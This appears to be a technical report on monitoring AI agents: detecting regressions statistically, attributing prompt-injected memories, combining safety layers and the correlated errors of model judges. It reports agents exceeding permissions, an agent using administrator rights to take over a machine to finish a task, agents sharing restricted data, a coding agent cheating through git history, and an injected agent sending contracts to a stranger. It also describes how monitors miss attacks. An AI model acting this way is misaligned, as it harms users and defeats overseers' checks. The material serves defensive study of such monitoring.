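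Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where the problems occurred, and the symptoms differed between hardware platforms. Users' reports eventually revealed the faults, but at first the company had no clear way to link the reports to a particular change. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

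The routing fault was difficult to see in an average. To illustrate with invented success rates, suppose 90% of normal requests get a good answer but only 80% of misrouted ones do. The sample sizes below would then give an 80% chance of detecting the fault at the 5% significance level.

| Comparison | Success rates | Requests needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic before the fault and with 0.8% misrouted | 90% and 89.92% | about 2.2 million |
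| All traffic before the fault and with 16% misrouted | 90% and 88.4% | about 5,900 |
| Correct servers and wrong servers | 90% and 80% | about 200 |

An evaluation with a few thousand questions would probably miss the routing fault even in its worst hour. If the record includes which group of servers handled each request, 200 requests from each group are enough to detect it. Even if only 0.8% of requests were misrouted, a large provider would have far more than 200 of them to sample. The average also described individual users' experience poorly, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on its production systems.

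### Agents that exceed their authority

An agent may also behave badly when neither the model nor the servers have changed. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, studied agents that go beyond what a task permits without being attacked. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email has the contact record it needs, but it also queries private customer records and searches a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. The paper calls this "authorization drift", but the term refers to crossing a boundary within one run, not to a lasting change.

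The researchers used a language model to write 648 tasks in seven fields, from personal finance to cloud computing. All the tools and data are mock. Each task has a permitted route, meant to be sufficient, and usually six tempting shortcuts. Software counts a violation when the agent makes a call that the task lists as forbidden, and a second language model judges whether the agent completed the work. The full study covers 13 models and 25,207 runs.

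| Model | Completed the task | Crossed a boundary | Completed it without crossing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

The models that completed the most tasks also crossed the most boundaries. Ministral-3-14B had the highest share of runs that were both successful and compliant, although some models completed more tasks. Llama-4-Maverick's low violation rate is weak evidence of restraint, because it usually failed to complete the tasks.

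Cao and colleagues acknowledge that these rates don't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use. A task entered the benchmark only if it led two trial models to commit at least two violations in eight runs. One of the trial models was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which may partly explain why it has the worst score. The violations were mostly avoidable, since at least one of eight models completed 86% of the tasks without crossing a boundary. However, a human auditor judged the permitted route workable in only 14 of the 20 tasks checked.

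The violations were consistent across runs, which makes them hard to detect with a behavioural baseline. Over four repetitions of the benchmark, the standard deviation of each model's violation rate was below two percentage points. On tasks where the three models with the highest violation rates crossed a boundary at least once, they did so in about 83% to 86% of runs. A baseline built from such runs would treat the overreach as normal, as would one built from a system that was compromised from the start, so the operator has to compare the agent's behaviour with its permissions.

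Agents tended to collect too much data early and midway through a run, and to expand the task or carry on too long in the second half. A limit on early searches would therefore miss much of the later overreach.

Cao and colleagues also tried a framework in which the agent plans its steps before carrying them out. It cut Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's violation rate from 61% to 8%, but among runs without a violation, the share that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%. An operator who tracked only violations would have missed this drop in completion.

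### Tracing a change to one memory

Stored notes can change an agent's behaviour long after the run that wrote them. In the earlier example, the email agent saved a web page's instruction on Monday and forwarded Dana's contracts on Thursday. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to identify which note was responsible when the agent has retrieved several at once.

Pan and colleagues restore the run to the moment before an action and continue it twice, once with the original notes and once with the suspect instruction removed from one of them. If the contracts are stolen only in the first version, that instruction probably caused the theft. Because agents vary between runs, they repeat each comparison three times and take a majority vote. They record whether removing the instruction changes the agent's next action, prevents an attack, prevents a policy violation, or lets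 a failed task succeed.

Repeating the rest of a run for every note is too slow for a live agent, so Pan and colleagues do it in advance. They use the results to train a 7-billion-parameter model that estimates each note's risk before the agent acts. The runs came from real models working on test tasks with planted notes, not from deployed agents. The table shows the results for agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna at a false-positive rate of 10%. A note is "harmful" if it had at least one of the four effects. The precision figures follow from the other columns.

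| Benchmark | Harmful notes among those retrieved | Caught by DriftGuard | Caught by Claude Opus 5, given examples | DriftGuard's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6.4% | 67% | 53% | 31% |
| AgentPoison | 10.6% | 73% | 56% | 46% |
| MPBench | 4.1% | 55% | 40% | 19% |

DriftGuard clearly outperformed a strong general model that had not been trained on such comparisons. Its estimates also depended on the situation in which the agent retrieved the note. On AgentPoison, withholding the run's history cut the main accuracy score, the area under the precision-recall curve, from 0.61 to 0.47 (a perfect detector scores 1). A detector therefore needs more than the note's text, and a note that looks routine may do more damage than one that looks strange.

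DriftGuard's precision would be much lower in ordinary use, where harmful notes are presumably rarer. It rewrites suspicious notes automatically, which saves reviewers work but also alters some harmless notes. The agents in the study retrieved four notes at a time, so if errors were independent, the system would alter at least one harmless note in 34% of retrievals at this setting.

### Weak evidence about long deployments

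There is much less evidence on whether agents get worse over months of use. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports a fall in task success from 87.3% to 50.6% and a threefold increase in human interventions, but all its figures come from 847 simulated workflows. They follow from the simulation's assumptions and are not evidence that any deployed agent has declined. The limitations section mentions data from financial-services applications, but the methods describe only simulation.

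The proposed measurement also has problems. Rath takes the first 20 interactions as the baseline. An agent that refuses 2% of requests has a 67% chance of refusing none of its first 20, so its later, perfectly normal refusals would look new. Rath then combines 12 measures into a stability index:

index = 0.30*R* + 0.25*T* + 0.25*C* + 0.20*B*

where *R* covers the consistency of responses, *T* tool use, *C* coordination between agents, and *B* behavioural limits such as error patterns. Each letter is the average of three measures between 0 and 1, with 1 for perfect stability. The index signals drift when it stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

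If the agent abandons its usual tools, so that all three tool measures fall to zero while everything else stays perfect, the index is exactly 0.75, which is not low enough to trigger an alarm. The increase in interventions is also partly circular, because the human intervention rate is one of the 12 measures used to decide which agents have drifted.

*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) tests a working tool for coding assistants, but only on a small scale. The tool compares each user request with short descriptions of good working habits and bad ones, such as assuming that a software release has succeeded without checking. The main result is an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.92, which means the tool has a 92% chance of ranking a random bad example as riskier than a random good one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

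That figure comes from 100 synthetic requests. Wang raised the score from 0.84 to 0.92 by adding ten descriptions based on requests that the tool had misclassified in the same test. Wang acknowledges that the result therefore doesn't show how well the tool would work on new data. The abstract also reports an AUC of 0.83 on requests from real sessions, but according to the evaluation section, those results are still to come. Even with a better test, the tool would measure the user's request, not the agent's response, so Dana's request for delivery terms would look harmless in every version of the contract theft.

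Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, measure how strongly each message in a conversation depends on the one before it. Replacing a message with one from another turn removed about 90% of the measured dependence. They have not yet tested whether the measure can detect drift, and they point out that a system can keep its messages connected while doing the wrong task.

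### A change in severity at OpenAI

OpenAI found stronger evidence of a real change when it searched the written reasoning and outputs of millions of past runs after the July incident. Agents probed infrastructure outside their tasks increasingly often during one training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the incident.

One case shows how training could encourage this. OpenAI told an agent to make a post on a test website display a particular update time, but the page had no control for setting the time. The agent explored its environment and found that its browser had administrator rights. It used them to gain wider control of the machine, then changed the time directly, and was rewarded for completing the task. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so the model could behave similarly in later tasks.

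By contrast, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant during the training run, but more serious cases, such as sharing data that other agents were not supposed to have, rose sharply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of every 10,000 runs contained an unauthorised message both early and late in training, while the number that shared data rose from 1 to 15. The overall rate would be flat, so no statistical test on that rate alone could detect the increase in serious cases.

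A baseline on the wrong quantity provides no protection, however much data it contains. This is why Anthropic's averages did not reveal the routing fault and why a count of violations made a failing agent look safer. Operators can reduce the risk by recording severity separately from frequency. For communication, they might count all messages, those that contain task data, and those that contain passwords or other credentials. The last count would usually be zero, so even a few cases would justify an investigation.

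Choosing those categories is easier in hindsight. OpenAI knew what to look for when it searched the old runs, and says this helped it find such behaviour. It also relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, so the measured rate could fall because agents had stopped misbehaving or because they had stopped writing about it.

A model's behaviour also depends on its setting. In a test that OpenAI created after the incident, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. A baseline from the product would therefore have been a poor guide to the same model's behaviour in a research environment.

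### Testing an update before accepting it

An operator who controls when an update takes effect can check it for changes first. Chishti and colleagues propose writing down the behaviour an application requires, grouping tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause, and blocking any update that fails a group's threshold. For a programming assistant, they suggest that more than 95% of the database code should pass its tests, all structured output should follow the required format, and no program should fail a security check.

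Scoring each group of tests separately matters because the average can improve while an important task gets worse. Suppose an update fixes 60 of 1,000 tests and breaks 40. The overall score rises by two percentage points, but all 40 new failures could involve invoices. Researchers call these new failures negative flips. The operator can find them only by comparing the old and new results for each test.

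Chishti and colleagues tested their approach on seven Claude models, using 25 prompts and running each three to five times by hand. Database and authentication code stayed fairly stable across versions, but structured output changed more. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt required Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its results in extra fields. Either change could break a program that reads the output, even if a person found the answer acceptable.

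In another case, Sonnet 4's version of a database function passed every test one day and failed a check for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests that the provider may have made an unannounced change. Ordinary variation is at least as plausible, because a model that fails a check 10% of the time has a 59% chance of passing it five times in a row.

The same variation affects strict thresholds. A suite of 25 prompts, each run five times, produces 125 answers. If a model breaks the required format in 0.5% of answers, it has a 53% chance of passing a rule that demands perfect compliance. The operator may then reject a good update or, more likely, get into the habit of rerunning the suite until it passes. It is better to let ordinary software check and repair the format, and to reserve zero tolerance for failures that would be unacceptable even once.

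For other tasks, the operator can decide in advance how much decline to accept. Suppose the current version passes 95% of the time and the operator will accept a fall of no more than two percentage points. If the new version is equally good, the operator needs about 1,500 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of showing, at the 5% significance level, that any fall is within that limit. That many runs is practical for short answers but expensive for agents that work for hours, so an operator may have to accept a larger margin for long tasks and release the update to a small share of users first.

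All this depends on the provider keeping the old version available during the tests. If the provider changes the model without notice, the operator can still run the suite on a schedule, but will usually learn of a failure only after some users have encountered it.

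## Combining signals from separate safety layers

When the email agent sent Dana's contracts to a stranger, none of its safety layers raised an alarm. The input classifier had scored the web page 0.41, and the agent had then sent a message to a new recipient. Neither record was unusual on its own, but an analyst who saw both together would probably have opened the run. Signal joining combines such records, and Hugging Face used it to detect the July 2026 intrusion.

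### Building a case from separate records

An operator has to translate the records into a common format, decide which ones belong together, set the maximum time between them, and score the resulting group.

Translation requires matching identifiers across layers as well as renaming fields. The agent framework records run r-204, the permission system records the agent's account, and the network sensor may record only a machine's address. To connect them, the operator needs a dated list of which run used which account on which machine. *A Comprehensive Approach to Intrusion Detection Alert Correlation* (Valeur, Vigna and colleagues, 2004), a classic account of signal joining in network security, shows that missing details can prevent a system from finding multi-step attacks. On one dataset, the paper's system found six such attacks, but it would have found none without an earlier stage that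 labelled each alert by attack type. On another, from a US Air Force laboratory, it found none because the alerts about network scans had lost the addresses of the scanned machines.

The operator can then match records on several kinds of key:

| Key | What it links | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Run | The steps of one task | It misses an attack spread over several runs |
| Identity | Runs by the same user or agent | It links unrelated runs that share an account |
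| Credential | Uses of one password or access token on different machines | It links every workload that holds the credential |
| Resource | Runs that used the same file, memory entry or server | A popular resource links almost everything |

If a poisoned note saved to memory on Monday causes a theft on Thursday, only that memory entry links the two runs. OpenAI's research workloads shared a package-store credential, so matching on it would have put all of them in one case. Some keys match only approximately, as when two sensors describe the same machine differently. Valdes and Skinner's *Probabilistic Alert Correlation* calculates how similar two alerts are on the features they share and merges them if the similarity is above an adjustable minimum.

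Valeur and colleagues illustrate the whole process with seven alerts from four sensors. An attacker scans a Linux web server, breaks in through a flaw in its software and gains administrator rights on the second attempt. Meanwhile, an unrelated worm tries an attack that works only on Microsoft's web server. The system merges two sensors' reports of the same scan if they arrive within 2 seconds. It sets the worm alert aside after checking that the machine doesn't run the targeted software. It groups alerts with the same source and target within 120 seconds, and links network alerts to the server's own alerts within 125 seconds, restarting the time limit at each new match. It then recognises the scan, the break-in and the gain of administrator rights as stages of one attack, allowing 20 minutes between stages, and sends the analyst a single high-priority alert.

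In Dana's run, 46 seconds passed between fetching the web page and sending the contracts, so a 120-second window would have grouped the two events but a 2-second window would not. The operator doesn't need a window to group events within a run if every record includes the run's identifier, but network records rarely include it.

A wide time window also creates coincidental matches. Suppose a service has a million runs a day, the classifier gives a moderately high score to 2% of harmless runs, and the network sensor records a new recipient in 1% of them. New recipients then appear about seven times a minute. If the operator joins records from the same minute, almost every moderately high score will be matched with a new recipient. Requiring both records to come from the same run reduces the chance matches to about 200 a day.

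Valeur and colleagues warn that joining alerts about failed attacks can produce attack scenarios that never happened. They set up two machines as bait and received about 260,000 attack alerts in ten days. Their checking tool classified 97% of those attacks as unsuccessful. A similar check for the email agent would query the mail server to see whether the message had left. None of the paper's datasets came with a complete answer key, so the researchers checked the groupings by hand. Their alert-reduction figures are therefore stronger evidence that the system leaves fewer alerts to read than that it groups them correctly.

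### Adding weak signals

Once the system has grouped the records, it needs to score them. Suppose three layers each report a reading 2.5 standard deviations above normal, and each has an alarm level of 4. No layer raises an alarm. Stouffer's method adds the readings and divides by the square root of their number, *k*:

*Z* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₖ) / √*k*

The result is 7.5 / √3 = 4.33, which is above the alarm level. If the readings follow a normal distribution, each layer reaches 2.5 in about one harmless run in 160. The combined value reaches 4.33 in only about one in 130,000, because three independent layers rarely give high readings at the same time by chance.

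Layers that tend to rise together need a larger divisor. If the average correlation between pairs is *ρ*, the formula becomes

*Z* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₖ) / √(*k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.5, the same three readings give 7.5 / √6 = 3.06, which doesn't trigger an alarm. A correlation of only 0.09 is enough to bring the result below 4. Adding more layers of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, because at a correlation of 0.5, any number of layers that each read 2.5 will give a combined value below 3.54.

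An operator who ignores the correlation and keeps dividing by √3 will get far more false alarms than expected. With an alarm level of 4, the operator would expect about 32 false alarms in a million harmless runs, but a correlation of 0.5 would produce about 2,300.

Most layers don't produce readings in standard deviations. A classifier's scores might cluster near zero with a long tail, so the operator has to convert them using past harmless runs. If 0.62% of those runs scored 0.41 or higher, a score of 0.41 corresponds to 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on a normal curve. The conversion is unreliable in the far tail, where there are few past runs, and when the baseline is out of date.

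Stouffer's method suits attacks that disturb several layers slightly, but it can dilute an attack that only one layer detects. Readings of 4.5, 0 and 0 combine to 2.6, even though the first layer would have raised an alarm by itself. Operators therefore often keep the individual alarms as well, which adds some false alarms.

### Likelihood ratios

A reading can be rare in harmless runs without being common in attacks. A likelihood ratio accounts for both by dividing the probability of a reading in a harmful run by its probability in a harmless one. If the layers are independent within each group of runs, the operator multiplies the ratios:

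odds after = odds before × [P(*s*₁ | harmful) / P(*s*₁ | harmless)] × [P(*s*₂ | harmful) / P(*s*₂ | harmless)] × …

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the readings of different layers, and "odds" means harmful runs per harmless run. If the ratios are correct, no other way of combining the same readings catches more attacks at the same false-positive rate.

The service in the earlier base-rate example had 10 attacks among a million daily runs, so the odds of an attack start at about 1 to 100,000. The following percentages are invented to show how the formula applies to Dana's run. A classifier score of 0.4 or more occurs in 20% of thefts and 1% of harmless runs, a ratio of 20. A new recipient appears in 80% of thefts and 2% of harmless runs, a ratio of 40. The agent sends attachments immediately after reading a web page in 60% of thefts and 0.1% of harmless runs, a ratio of 600. Multiplying the three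 ratios gives 480,000, which raises the odds of theft to 4.8 to 1, an 83% chance.

However, new recipients may be more common among harmless runs that send attachments. If 10% of those runs have a new recipient, the second ratio should be 80/10 = 8 instead of 40, and the chance of theft falls to 49%. The general rule is to calculate each layer's ratio given the earlier layers' results. Operators can estimate the harmless percentages from ordinary traffic, but they usually have to estimate the theft percentages from staged attacks, which may not resemble real ones.

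### Requiring one, two or all three alarms

Many layers report only yes or no, and the simplest way to combine them is to count alarms. Take three independent detectors that each catch 90% of attacks and flag 1% of harmless runs. Each alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 90. In the million-run service, the possible rules give:

| Rule | Attacks caught, of 10 | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
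| One detector alone | 9.0 | about 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Any of the three | 9.99 | about 30,000 | 0.03% |
| At least two of the three | 9.7 | about 300 | 3% |
| All three | 7.3 | about 1 | 88% |

Requiring all three alarms removes nearly every false alert but lowers recall, the share of attacks caught, from 90% for one detector to 73%. Accepting any alarm raises recall to 99.9% but triples the false alerts. Requiring two out of three looks like the best compromise because it catches more attacks than one detector and produces about a thirtieth of the false alerts.

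These results depend heavily on independence. A security newsletter that quotes an attacker's instructions could set off an input classifier, a monitor of the model's reasoning and a judge that reads the whole run. If some of each detector's false positives are common to all three in this way, the all-must-fire rule gives:

| Share of each detector's false positives common to all three | False alerts a day | Precision |
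|---|---|---|
| None | about 1 | 88% |
| 1% | about 100 | 7% |
| 10% | about 1,000 | 0.7% |
| All | about 10,000 | 0.07% |

If all three layers share just one false positive in a hundred, most of the gain from combining them disappears, because independent false positives coincide so rarely that even a few shared ones outnumber those coincidences.

Shared misses have a different effect. If half of the attacks that each detector misses are invisible to all three, the any-may-fire rule catches 95% of attacks instead of 99.9%. The all-must-fire rule catches 81% instead of 73%, because the remaining attacks are easier for every detector to catch. An operator therefore has to measure dependence separately on harmless and harmful runs. Attackers also have a reason to look for attacks that every layer misses, so these may be more common in the future than in past data.

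### Programs written independently

The assumption of independence has a long history in software engineering. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program to the same specification, and a voting system accepts the majority answer. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides whether radar readings justify launching an interceptor missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment.

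In a million further tests, 23 of the programs succeeded more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently. As many as eight failed on the same test. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs, and the first common faults that the researchers examined appeared in programs from both universities.

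The programmers made similar mistakes because some parts of the problem were harder than others. For example, more than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot about 180 degrees. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that small differences in how people developed the software would do little to reduce such shared failures. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the original experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. The original paper covered one small program and concluded only that voting might be less reliable than the theory predicted.

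Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They generated 69 programs, using 23 models, five agent products and three programming languages, and kept the 48 that passed all 200 acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

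Voting still reduced failures, from 387 tests for the average program to 131 for the average group of three, although independent failures at the same rates would have brought that below one. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed, while the remaining 5,452 averaged about 416 failures, slightly more than the average single program. The benefit therefore depended mostly on which programs were in the group.

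*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on 224 programming problems. Combining five programs by majority vote raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or prompt style.

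### Language models that make the same mistakes

Many safety layers are now language models, so agreement between them is weaker evidence if different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models both answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time by chance. On the other, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

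Errors were more similar among models from the same company and among more accurate models, even those from different companies. A model used as a judge will mark a wrong answer as correct if it makes the same mistake, so the judges in the study overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reached similar conclusions with a similarity measure that adjusts for accuracy and uses the probabilities models assign to each answer. Across 130 models, more capable models made more similar errors. Nine judges also tended to give higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because better models are both more accurate and more similar to good judges, but correlations of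 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. In one case, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge gave a small Qwen model 71% and a more accurate Llama model 67%.

The models in both studies are now old, but the problem persists. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

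These percentages come from exam questions and do not carry over to safety verdicts. A layer that can answer only "harmful" or "harmless" has one way to be wrong on any given run, so two layers that err on the same run always give the same wrong answer. The relevant measure for such layers is how often they err on the same runs. Still, the studies give operators good reason not to treat agreement between two model judges as two independent pieces of evidence.

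### A judge model and a telemetry monitor

Layers that work in different ways may have different weaknesses. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) compares a judge model with a statistical monitor that makes no model calls. The monitor turns each step of a run into a list of numbers describing the text, the model's uncertainty about its tokens, and the action taken. It learns from healthy runs to predict the next step's numbers, then accumulates the prediction errors using a cumulative sum (CUSUM). Dubey set the alarm level so that about 5% of healthy validation runs would exceed it. The monitor scores each step in less than a millisecond.

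The whole study covers 2,823 runs, mostly with small open models and some with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dubey introduced faults into many of them, such as endless loops, a series of tool errors, a change of goal, or corrupted material in the agent's context. The paper is inconsistent about how realistic the runs were. Dubey writes in one place that all of them used real tools and in another that 770 did.

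Gemini 2.5 Flash also served as the judge, on a labelled subset with 161 distinct prompts. It caught 55% of the faults (95% confidence interval 44% to 65%) and flagged 5% of healthy runs. It caught all 21 cases in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those with corrupted context. The monitor caught every case of corrupted context on the same collection of runs.

This is encouraging evidence that different kinds of layer can catch faults that others miss, but the split between them varied across collections. On other collections, the monitor caught between 5% and 50% of malformed tool results and at most 20% of cases in which the agent received the wrong document. Pooled over ten collections, the monitor and its variants caught just under 30% of content faults. Dubey then added measurements designed for these faults, which raised the figure to just under 60%. The monitor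 also caught 66% to 86% of goal changes on four of five collections, so the judge was not the only layer that could detect them there. The judge detected goal drift in all 21 attempts, but with so few attempts, its true detection rate could be as low as 84%.

Dubey also simulated having the monitor call the judge only for suspicious steps. With an assumed judge that caught 90% of faults, this arrangement kept 82% of the detections from judging every step while making 8% of the calls. With the rates measured for the real judge, it kept only 43% of those detections.

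Other results limit how far operators can rely on the monitor. When Dubey trained it on runs by a Qwen model and applied it to a Llama model doing the same tasks, it ranked failures no better than chance and flagged 75% of healthy runs. Retraining on the Llama runs solved the problem. The monitor also ranked 11 naturally occurring failures at or below chance. On ATBench, an outside collection of safe and unsafe runs, it caught 31% of the unsafe runs. It caught about half of those in which the agent used excessive privileges, but only 4% of those with inaccurate information.

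Very simple checks did better than the monitor where they applied. One recalculates any total that the agent reports from the tool results it received, and another confirms that the agent made every required call. Together they caught 96% of failures and flagged none of 63 correct runs, while the monitor caught 54% of the same failures and flagged 11 of the 63. Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in that set, so a later test on new tasks is fairer. In that test, the checks caught 93% of failures and flagged none of 64 correct runs, though the true false-positive rate could still be almost 5%. The checks work only when a task has a total to recalculate or a known list of required calls. They were most useful against invented figures, which an agent can report while its behaviour looks normal.

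### Measuring dependence

An operator can check whether two layers err on the same cases by applying both to labelled runs and counting the four possible outcomes. Dubey reports these counts for two versions of the telemetry monitor on 1,002 runs with introduced faults. One version accumulates evidence over several steps, and the other uses the Mahalanobis distance to measure how unusual each step is.

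| | Distance monitor caught it | Distance monitor missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulating monitor caught it | 372 | 273 |
| Accumulating monitor missed it | 57 | 300 |

The accumulating monitor missed 357 runs and the distance monitor missed 573. If layers *i* and *j* make *F*ᵢ and *F*ⱼ errors on *T* runs, Nogueira and colleagues calculate the overlap expected under independence, *E*, and its variance as

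*E* = *F*ᵢ × *F*ⱼ / *T*

Var = *F*ᵢ × *F*ⱼ × (*T* − *F*ᵢ) × (*T* − *F*ⱼ) / (*T*² × (*T* − 1))

Here *E* is 357 × 573 / 1,002, or about 204, but both monitors missed 300 faults. The difference is almost 13 standard deviations, so chance can't plausibly explain it. The correlation between their results is 0.40. An operator who accepted an alarm from either one would catch 70% of the faults, compared with 64% for the better monitor alone. If the monitors' misses had been independent, the operator would have caught 80%.

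Accepting either alarm also increases false positives. Dubey trained a combined detector to avoid this. Based on the rates reported for each cell of the table, it caught about 600 of the 1,002 faults, fewer than the 645 caught by the accumulating monitor alone. On each of eight datasets, it caught fewer faults than whichever monitor worked better there. But its detection rate did not collapse on any dataset, so it is a sensible choice for an operator who doesn't know in advance which monitor will suit a new agent.

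A table that pools all faults can show dependence between detectors because some faults are hard for all of them to catch. Suppose two detectors each catch 90% of loops and 10% of corrupted documents, and their errors are independent within each group. If half the faults are loops and half are corrupted documents, 41% of faults will be missed by both detectors, although their overall miss rates of 50% would predict 25%. Separate tables for loops and corrupted documents would show that the operator needs a layer that can read documents rather than another general detector.

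The harmless runs need their own table. Suppose two detectors each flag 1,000 of 100,000 harmless runs. If their false alarms were independent, we would expect both to flag the same run 10 times. If that happens 100 times, the second detector flags 10% of the harmless runs that the first has flagged, instead of 1%. If it still catches 90% of the attacks that the first has flagged, its likelihood ratio falls from 90 to 9.

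Overall agreement is a poor substitute for these tables. Goel and colleagues start from an existing measure called error consistency, which compares observed agreement with the amount expected by chance:

consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If two layers are each right on 90% of runs and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of runs. If they do so on 91%, their consistency is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. But when only ten runs in a million are attacks, this result depends almost entirely on harmless runs and gives almost no information about attacks that both layers miss.

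Some joint errors are too rare to measure directly. If the three detectors never all fire on the same run in 10,000 harmless runs, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or 300 false alerts a day in the service with a million daily runs. The operator can measure how often each pair fires together much more accurately, but those pairwise rates don't determine how often all three will fire together.

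How the operator collects the data also affects the table. If the input classifier blocks a request, the later layers never examine it, so the table lacks the cases most useful for comparing the layers. During a test, the operator should let every layer score each run without blocking, in an environment where the staged attacks can't do damage. Labels should come from people, known staged attacks or checks of the outcome. If a model judge supplies the labels, it may make the same mistakes as a model-based layer, which would make that layer look better than it is.

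### Making layers fail differently

The most direct way to reduce dependence between layers is to give them different inputs. If two monitors read the same transcript, a false tool result like the one in the July incident can mislead both, even if different companies wrote them. A record from the mail server would not contain the same false information. It also helped that Dubey's simple checks compared the agent's statements with its tool results instead of looking for unusual behaviour.

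The results on voting among programs suggest that when two layers must both be language models, using different models is better than giving the same model different prompts. Even models from different companies are not independent, and the company's name may be a poor guide to a model's origins. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from Writer, another AI company, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

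Training data matters for smaller classifiers as well. If two teams train input filters on the same published collection of attacks, both filters may miss an attack unlike anything in it. One team could instead train on its own staged attacks, or build a detector that learns only from harmless runs. The operator can test whether this worked by withholding some kinds of attack from both teams and counting how many of those attacks both filters miss.

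Safety layers can also fail together when they share an owner. If one administrator account controls the network sensor, the tool gateway and the log storage, an intruder who obtains that account can disable all three, and so can a single configuration error. Separate teams with separate credentials make this less likely, but their records are harder to join unless the teams agree on identifiers and keep their clocks synchronised.

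A second detector that errs independently of the first can be worth some loss of accuracy. Suppose an operator already has the first detector from the harmless-run example and is choosing a second. One candidate catches 90% of attacks but has a 10% chance of repeating any false alarm from the first. Another catches only 60% but errs independently, with a false-positive rate of 1%. After the first detector raises an alarm, an alarm from the more accurate candidate multiplies the odds of an attack by 9, and one from the less accurate candidate multiplies them by 60.

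## Clustering and anomaly detection in agent logs

Combining safety layers doesn't help against an attack that none of them is designed to detect. Somebody has to think of a malicious phrase before writing a rule to block it, and a trained classifier learns from examples people have already labelled. A language model judge has wider knowledge, but it can also overlook a problem that nobody has described to it. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action by a coding agent that was supposed to repair a program. The agent had run `git log`, which lists a project's past changes, and found the official repair there. Claude called this routine, and recognised the cheating only after the researchers gave it a report describing the loophole.

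Clustering and anomaly detection start from records of agent runs instead of a list of known harms. For both methods, software first converts each run into a form it can compare with others. In clustering, it then groups similar runs and labels the groups, and people read a few examples from each group to decide what it means. In anomaly detection, it scores runs and ranks them by how unusual they are.

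### Representing a run

The conversion discards information, and the later steps can't recover it. Dana's run, in which the email agent sent three contracts to a stranger, could take any of these forms:

| Representation | Dana's run | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical features | 5 spans, 1 web page, 1 email, 3 attachments | The order of events and the meaning of the text |
| Event sequence | Request, delegate, fetch page, call model, send email | Arguments, such as the recipient |
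| Graph | Web page → research agent → email agent → outside address | The wording of the messages |
| Embedding | Several hundred numbers, close to those of other runs about suppliers | Small details, such as one unfamiliar address |
| Model-written summary | "Emailed documents to a contact, to answer a supplier's question" | Whatever the model considered unimportant |

Embeddings of raw text tend to group runs by subject, so two coding agents doing the same thing in different projects can end up far apart because the file names differ. Zhong and colleagues therefore have a model summarise each action without using names from the project, in one short line for what the agent did and another for why. In one of their tests, a reviewer following the tool's suggested order would reach the first case of cheating after 3 actions with these summaries and after 31 without them.

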